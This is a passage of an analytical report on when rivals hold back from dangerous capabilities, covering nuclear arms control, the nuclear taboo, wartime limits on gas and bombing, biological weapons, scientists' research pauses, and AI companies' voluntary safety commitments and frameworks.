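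Bush could move quickly because he did not negotiate. He announced his own terms and invited Gorbachev to respond, which avoided the long bargaining that Fearon's model predicts for patient rivals. He also skipped verification, so the two sides exchanged no binding data on the warheads and set up no inspections.

Each side could plainly have kept its weapons, but how much each sacrificed by giving them up is less clear. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in eastern Europe, had dissolved that summer, and nuclear shells with a range of a few dozen kilometres could now hit little except friendly countries. The American navy found nuclear weapons on ships a nuisance. Bush kept the bombs that American aircraft carried in Europe, which he valued more. He also had a motive that had little to do with the balance of forces. The collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads, which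 would endanger both countries, and he wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to gather them up. The case shows that rivals can act quickly when weapons have lost much of their value and leaving them in place is dangerous for everybody. It is weaker evidence about weapons that either side badly wants.

The lack of verification caused problems later. American officials have said since 2004 that Russia did not keep all its promises, especially those about ground forces. Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many tactical warheads it still has. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls its own estimates highly uncertain, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites estimates that Russia has about ten times as many tactical warheads as the United States.

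Topwar.ru's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, which gives a Russian version of the Bulletin's estimate, puts the figure at about 1,794. The Bulletin's analysts had raised it after the American military command responsible for nuclear forces published its own estimate of up to 2,000. Five years earlier, the command had predicted that Russia's tactical arsenal would grow substantially, but the analysts see no sign that it has.

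Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 13,000 warheads to more than 20,000. Even using the lowest estimate for 1991 and the highest for today, Russia has eliminated about 85 per cent of them. It may therefore have broken particular promises while carrying out most of the reduction. Part of that reduction would have happened anyway, since Soviet warheads had short service lives and Russia in the 1990s could not afford to replace them all. This is the selection effect von Stein looked for in treaties, and nobody can measure it here without records of what Moscow would otherwise have kept.

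### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers and provided for inspections to verify compliance. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

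In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently gave no answer before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. He wanted a new agreement that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but China refused to take part.

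Russian officials then promised to keep to the central limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In August, Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) reported that this was still Russian policy, although the two governments were not discussing a new agreement. The article also says that the two countries agreed in February to observe the limits for at least six months. This conflicts with the account of the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who told reporters at the time that he could hardly imagine an informal extension.

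The United States made no matching promise and prepared to deploy more nuclear weapons. The air force command in charge of its land-based missiles said it was ready, if ordered, to put extra warheads on them and to make all its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. Each of the 400 missiles carries one warhead but was designed to carry three, so a full load would add 800. In March the air force tested one of the missiles with more than one unarmed warhead, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*.

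These preparations for an arms race may help to deter a breach, but to the other side they look much like the first stage of one.

Outsiders cannot now tell with confidence whether either country remains within the New START limits. The Exchange Monitor cites an estimate of about 1,770 deployed warheads on each side, which is above the limit of 1,550 but does not prove a breach. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the estimate includes all the weapons stored at bomber bases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that Russia's heaviest missiles carry only five warheads each to meet the treaty limit, although they can carry ten. Because this estimate assumes that Russia complied, it cannot be used as evidence of compliance.

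Changes in American nuclear planning may yet reduce the pressure to build more long-range weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is considering whether to put less weight on the ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces before they are used. That aim has long driven arms races, because a state that holds it has more targets to cover whenever its enemy adds missiles. If the United States dropped that aim, falling behind would do it less harm, and it could let China's arsenal grow without having to match it.

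In November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long argued that its arsenal is too small to include in a three-way treaty. Even if Russia and the United States are both willing to restrain themselves towards each other, they may therefore fail to agree because China is catching up.

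### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the American attacks on Japan in August 1945, although several could have. It is difficult to explain why this restraint has lasted.

Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It does less to explain why neither used nuclear weapons in wars against enemies that had none. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral prohibition had grown strong enough that American leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not do. Others see a tradition of prudence. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), stressed leaders' concern for their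 country's reputation and for the precedent a nuclear attack would set.

| | Deterrence | Prudence | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why leaders hold back | The enemy or its protector could retaliate | Use would achieve too little, anger allies or set a precedent | Use would be wrong |
| Against an enemy that cannot retaliate | They use the weapon if it helps | They hold back while the wider costs outweigh the gain | They hold back even if it would help |
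| What private records should show | Estimates of retaliation | A weighing of gains and costs | Refusal to consider the option, or shame at doing so |

The American records contain evidence both for and against self-restraint. In March 1953, with the Korean War still going on, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a meeting of the National Security Council that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. The minutes show that an inhibition already existed, but that both men regarded it as an obstacle and did not share it.

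In a secret 1967 report, four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam against troops scattered in forests, and that American bases would make much better targets if the Soviet Union or China supplied them to the other side. Their argument was entirely practical. One of the four, Freeman Dyson, later said he was alarmed to hear a senior figure suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing. People who find an act repugnant may argue against it on practical grounds because they expect those to persuade, so a purely practical official memo does not prove that nobody had moral objections.

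The Gulf War of 1991 better supports Tannenwald's argument. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, wrote in *A World Transformed* (1998) that nobody proposed using nuclear weapons and that Bush ruled them out in private, even in reply to a chemical attack. In public, the administration kept the benefit of the threat by letting Iraq fear the opposite. But nuclear weapons were also militarily unattractive. Colin Powell, the senior military officer, recalled in his memoirs that he had commissioned a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, which showed that seriously damaging a single division in the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons.

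Taboo and prudence are also hard to separate in principle. If allies and voters think nuclear use is monstrous, a president who does not share that view will still expect a backlash. Their moral belief then restrains him, but his private papers will contain only calculations. Tannenwald's account allows for this, which makes the taboo more plausible as a cause but also harder to disprove.

The best test would be a war in which a nuclear strike would clearly help, the enemy could not retaliate, and outsiders would care little. If leaders still refused to strike, that would show a taboo. No such case is on record, perhaps because few such wars have occurred. Russia's restraint in Ukraine does not qualify. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has nuclear-armed backers, and Russia's partners in Asia have warned against nuclear use. Fear of retaliation, concern about outsiders' reactions and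 a taboo would therefore all predict Russia's restraint.

Changes in the weapons could provide another test. If leaders hold back because nuclear weapons are clumsy, they should be more willing to use smaller and more accurate ones, whereas a true taboo should not depend on yield. According to the Arms Control Association, new American guidance would give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that he wanted to offer the president credible and rational nuclear options. Such planning fits badly with the idea that use has become unthinkable, but it falls short of use, and governments drew up similar plans throughout the Cold War. The surveys and war games described earlier gave conflicting results, with a public quite willing to approve a strike and officials reluctant to order one.

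### Gas, submarines and city bombing in the Second World War

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares three limits within one war, which allows a better comparison than a single long peace does. When Britain and Germany went to war in 1939, both said they wanted to avoid poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, and the bombing of civilians. They kept the limit on gas for the whole war but broke the other two within about a year. The rivals, their leaders and their hatred of each other were the same in all three cases, so none of these can explain the difference.

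| | Rules in 1939 | Could the victim retaliate? | What the armed services wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | A ban on use, agreed in 1925 | Yes | Neither side's army was keen on gas | Both held back |
| Submarines | Detailed rules, agreed in 1936 | Partly, since Britain depended more on shipping | The German navy wanted to attack merchant ships | Both raced |
| City bombing | No treaty in force | Yes | The British air force wanted to bomb the enemy's homeland | Both raced |

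Neither law nor fear of retaliation explains the pattern. The submarine rules were the most exact of the three. They required a submarine to see a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it, yet they failed early. Both governments dreaded air raids on their own cities, but the limit on bombing still broke down.

Legro's explanation is organisational culture, the way of fighting that a service has trained for and believes in. The German submarine arm existed to cut off trade and kept pressing Hitler to relax the rules. The British air force had been built on the belief that bombers could win a war by striking the enemy's homeland, and in May 1940 the cabinet let it attack industrial targets in the Ruhr. Soldiers on both sides saw gas as a defensive nuisance that slowed an advance. They prepared for it, but nobody with influence campaigned to use it.

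Accidents led to escalation more readily where a military service already wanted to escalate. On the day Britain entered the Second World War, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, killing more than 100 people. Hitler tightened the restrictions on submarine attacks, but the navy gradually loosened them in the following months. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and the British bombed Berlin the next night. In December 1943 a German raid on the Italian port of Bari struck an American ship secretly loaded with mustard gas. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side responded by starting gas warfare.

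Deterrence still explains more of the restraint in using gas than a simple reading of Legro suggests. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against enemies with little ability to retaliate in kind. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on German cities, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Germany had discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but it held back partly because its experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too.

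A simpler explanation than Legro's is that gas was less tempting because it probably could not have won the war, while submarines and bombers might have. Culture and usefulness are hard to separate, because a military service that dislikes a weapon will not work hard to find out what it can do. Legro also has only three cases, which differ in several ways. His result nonetheless reveals a gap in the models of earlier sections, where each player is a single decision-maker. Two governments with the same payoffs on paper may behave differently if one contains a powerful department whose purpose is to take the dangerous step.

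### Nixon's renunciation and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. No treaty required any of this, and Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same.

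The United States could have continued its biological weapons programme. The programme had run for more than 25 years, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that an aircraft could spread germs over a very large area. But Nixon thought the country would lose little by giving it up. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His advisers also saw that poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would reduce the advantage that expensive weapons gave the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep more of the programme than Nixon did.

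The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the renunciation into a general ban on developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to bring it into force in 1975, while expanding its own weapons programme. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an effort that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated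 meat, and some Western scientists accepted that account. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories.

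Restraint failed here in two ways. The United States could not see that the Soviet Union was racing, and the Soviet side did not believe that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, 22 years after the renunciation, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses.

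Americans may have encouraged the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret biological programme. If he is right, one part of the government was undermining another part's signal. The false reports would not fully explain the Soviet expansion, because Soviet scientists were also lobbying for money to catch up in molecular biology, and the military was a good source of it. The convention may also have made the work more attractive, since a secret weapon is worth more against a rival that has disarmed.

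For almost two decades the Soviet Union raced against a rival that was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma this would have been the worst outcome for the United States. The decision may still have served American interests, because Nixon's advisers did not think they were in a prisoner's dilemma. If a weapon adds little to what a state already has, the state loses little by falling behind and does best to hold back regardless of what its rival does. On this reasoning, a second American programme would have cost money and risked accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk without making a Soviet attack any less likely, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter one.

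It is harder to assess whether restraint kept biological weapons from spreading. By the late 1980s American officials said that about ten countries were working on them, more than in 1969. The number might have been higher if the United States had gone on refining its methods and publishing them, but nobody can show this. The ban made such programmes shameful enough for governments to hide them, and this probably kept some of them small, though not the Soviet one.

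Nixon's reasoning also depended on what biological weapons could do in 1969. Soviet researchers spent the following years trying to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and Alibek wrote that the military planned to deliver smallpox by long-range missile. Such a weapon would have been more valuable than the one Nixon gave up, and the United States would have found out about it late.

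## Scientists who paused their own research

Governments made most of the decisions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but scientists have sometimes tried to hold back dangerous work themselves, usually without a law or treaty to back them. Those who paused risked losing credit for a discovery to a rival laboratory, and perhaps the funding that came with it.

### Fission: one refusal, then a year of silence

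In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working with physicists at Columbia University, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

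Only one other group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, was running a similar experiment. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

By the end of March Szilard and his friends had a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed, as did Niels Bohr, a competing group in Washington and two leading British physicists. Szilard wanted Columbia to stay silent even if the French kept publishing. Joliot-Curie would then have a reason to join, because Columbia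 would know his results while he did not know theirs.

Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. That report concerned a different, harmless effect. His colleagues later recalled other reasons. He disliked secrecy on principle, and they all expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Also, if others published first, the French might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

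The doubt about others' compliance is typical of an assurance game, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have carried more weight. But the desire to be first would have remained. On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

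A year later American physicists succeeded in censoring themselves. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Physicists whose papers were withheld could expect to publish later, with the original date attached. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government. The secrecy remained voluntary until the wartime atomic bomb project made it compulsory.

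By then Germany was defeating France, and one physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Self-censorship also required less sacrifice than in 1939, because British, French and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when the war began. Breit needed a few editors to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree.

To keep ahead of Germany, the Americans withheld publications but continued the research. They were cooperating with people on their own side, so the case provides little evidence about restraint between enemies. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed that Western journals had stopped mentioning fission and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to start work on a bomb.

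### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

By 1974 biologists could join genes from different species and grow the result in bacteria. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. The eleven signers admitted that they had few data on whether the danger was real.

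The signers included inventors of the technique, who could have gone ahead at once. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but a biologist who secretly broke the pause would have gained little, because a discovery brings no credit until it is published.

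In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to continue the pause. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks, filtered exhaust air and compulsory showers. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

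The pause therefore lasted seven months for most of the work. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates its end to 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it paid for.

Critics objected that the scientists had set the limits themselves to keep outsiders from doing so. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him and argues that many American biologists used self-regulation to head off legislation. It adds that the organisers kept ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda, and that participants did not consider the release of modified crops, which later caused years of conflict.

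Later events support part of this charge. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), biologists lobbied furiously against a restrictive bill in New York in 1977, and the governor vetoed it. Kennedy's bill for a national commission died in Congress, and the NIH's advisory committee soon began to relax its rules. Fear of outsiders was also present at Asilomar. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a non-scientist who took part recalls that his task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

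The charge fits the meeting better than it fits the original letter. Biologists who wanted only to be left alone would be unlikely to have drawn public attention to a danger that few outsiders had heard of, or to have asked the NIH to set up an oversight committee. *Self-Regulation of Science* disagrees with the critics and credits the researchers with real concern for public health and the NIH guidelines with four decades of success. The feared epidemics never came, but this could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small.

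### Bird flu: sixty days that became a year

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In December the American government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others announced that they would pause for 60 days any work to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

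The scientists best able to continue had therefore agreed to stop, but they had already made their viruses, so they were putting off only the follow-up work. Their choice was also not entirely free. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues were worried about a government ban. The NIH had paid for both studies and said it would observe the pause too, so anyone who broke it might have lost their funding.

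The scientists extended the pause while governments reviewed their safety rules. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that, in these reviews, Dutch advisers had approved the type of laboratory Fouchier had used, while Canada's health agency had required the highest level of containment for such viruses. On 23 January 2013 the scientists declared the pause over. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that some countries had met the pause's aims and others were close. Researchers who worked in the United States or had US funding were to wait until the US government had settled its rules.

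People disagreed about what the year had achieved. virology.ws' *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013) called the pause ill-conceived and meant only to calm public concern. A *Nature* editorial raised the opposite concern, that there was still no independent analysis of the risks and benefits, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *As work on lethal bird flu research resumes, debate continues*. Both criticisms have some merit. The scientists had said from the start that they wanted time to explain the benefits of their research, and they, not an outside body, decided when they had done enough. But the pause gave governments time to write new rules.

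In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments of this kind on flu and two other viruses. That halt lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as the scientists' own pause.

### Mirror life: a warning in advance

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so both might fail to stop it.

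In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. In a 299-page technical report, they also asked funders not to support such work and scientists to pause it, according to the American immunologists' association (AAI, 2025). Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four leaders of a large government-funded project on mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several others had also regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

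Institutions have responded mostly with advice and meetings. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 conference on Asilomar's legacy signed a statement against creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American National Academies held a workshop on how to govern the technical steps that lead towards mirror bacteria and published the proceedings in 2026. A Carnegie Endowment working group includes scientists from Chinese institutions, which matters because laboratories elsewhere could continue the work if only Western ones paused.

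Scientists have held further meetings in Paris and Manchester, and in Singapore in September 2026. In July 2026 the research institute RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, according to the news site KZ24.

The moratorium has held, as Mint says, but that tells us little so far. In 2024 the researchers thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has had the chance to break the promise that matters most. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is also proving harder than the wide agreement about its dangers would suggest.

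One difficulty is deciding where to stop. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and the researchers who warned about mirror cells want that work to continue, but better methods for making large mirror molecules could also make it easier to build a mirror cell. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups stopped cooperating when they could not tell where the danger began. Biologists who agree that nobody should build a mirror cell may similarly disagree about which earlier step goes too far.

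### A breach by one scientist

In March 2015 a group of prominent biologists, including two organisers of the 1974 pause, proposed a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

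He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic's help and a cheap, widely available technique. A few foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public. Other scientists' disapproval might have deterred someone who valued their good opinion, but He seems to have expected admiration. His breach defeated the purpose of the moratorium for the children whose genes he edited, although it did not set off an immediate rush to copy him.

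### Why some pauses held

| | Groups able to go ahead | Commercial or military value | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Who controlled the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two or three | Nuclear power, perhaps a bomb | Yes, since the breach was a publication | No common funder |
| Fission, 1940 | Several in America | A possible weapon in wartime | Yes, for the same reason | No common funder, but a few editors controlled publication |
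| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number | Large, but years away | Mainly through publication | Largely the NIH in America |
| Bird flu | A few | Mostly public health | Mainly through publication | The NIH, for both leading teams |
| Edited babies | Many | Fame, perhaps a fertility business | Not reliably before a birth | No common funder |
| Mirror life | None yet | Little for living cells, more for molecules | Unclear | Mostly public funders |

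In 1939, an attempted pause failed because one of the two or three competing groups refused, so having few competitors was not enough. Where pauses held, a few funders or editors could penalize anyone who broke them. There are too few cases to show that this is why they held, and other differences, such as the war in 1940, could explain part of the pattern. Such penalties would also do little to restrain a company or government that funds its own research and doesn't want to publish.

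The successful pauses are weaker evidence about rivals who are close to a prize. Scientists who give up a distant goal lose little. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a prize ten years away is worth about a third of what it would be worth today. These scientists can also resume after a year without falling far behind, and they seldom have investors to repay. An early pause is useful because it gives governments time to act before anyone has much to lose, but its success does not show that it would last once the technique worked.

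Mint's columnist contrasts mirror life with AI and thinks that five conditions were necessary for the pause. The researchers agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, their community was small, and its pioneers were willing to give up their own work. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its position on developing it first. But a single case in which all five conditions held cannot show which of them mattered. When rivals are near a valuable prize, commercial money or a state's position will usually be at stake.

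Joliot-Curie's position in 1939 was closer to theirs. He knew he had a competitor, he hoped to raise money for an industry based on his results, and he chose to publish.

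## What AI developers have promised and how far they complied

AI developers compete for customers and investors, so they have more reason than most scientists to continue their work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies have nevertheless made many written promises about safety since 2018. Only a few are promises to stop, and most are promises to disclose or check something, which a company can do without slowing development.

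### Early pledges

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Most conditional commitments require the rival to hold back, but OpenAI's promise to drop out lets the rival finish. If every developer kept such a promise, whoever was behind would drop out and the leader could be careful without being overtaken. That would remove the danger of close contests in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and a company that thinks it is the safest is unlikely to decide that any rival does.

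Seven AI companies made commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, followed by eight more in September and Apple a year later. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They would also share information about risks, report what their models could and could not do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The commitments contained no promise to stop and did not say what a company should do if a test went badly.

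At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined them later. Each company would set its own thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

By December 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft in time for the deadline but took until August to finish it. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. These disputes are all about documents, because outsiders can see when a document appears but, until a model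 reaches a threshold, cannot see whether its developer would really stop.

### Auditing the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then checked what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, scoring each question 1 if they found enough evidence and 0 if they did not.

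The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero. The other five, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore averaged a little over 50 per cent.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop their own models. The scores can also overstate a company's compliance, because a yes-or-no question about whether it advances safety research doesn't measure how much research it does.

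The audit cannot show whether signing changed anything either. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places, and early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. This could be a selection effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publicly report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about it and what they would not otherwise have done.

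The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on AI development, has a broader scope. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people could no longer control. The grades reflect the experts' opinion of how well a company prepares for danger, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a low grade.

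### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

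The clause follows the reasoning of Tan's model, in which a player gains nothing by holding back once its rival is going ahead. That reasoning is weaker when each additional unsafe system adds to the danger, for example by giving more criminals access to a weapon. OpenAI's conditions account for this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

If several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful one can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. The first two can each drop to 4 and still be more careful than the third. The average would then fall from 6 to about 3.7.

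Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, when it committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In a footnote added to the 2024 version, much like OpenAI's clause, Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and that it would then press the American government to regulate.

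Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it had a significant lead and could not make a strong case that the risks were under control. Without such a lead, it does not promise to stop. The new policy instead requires regular public risk reports and a published plan of safety goals.

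Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead.

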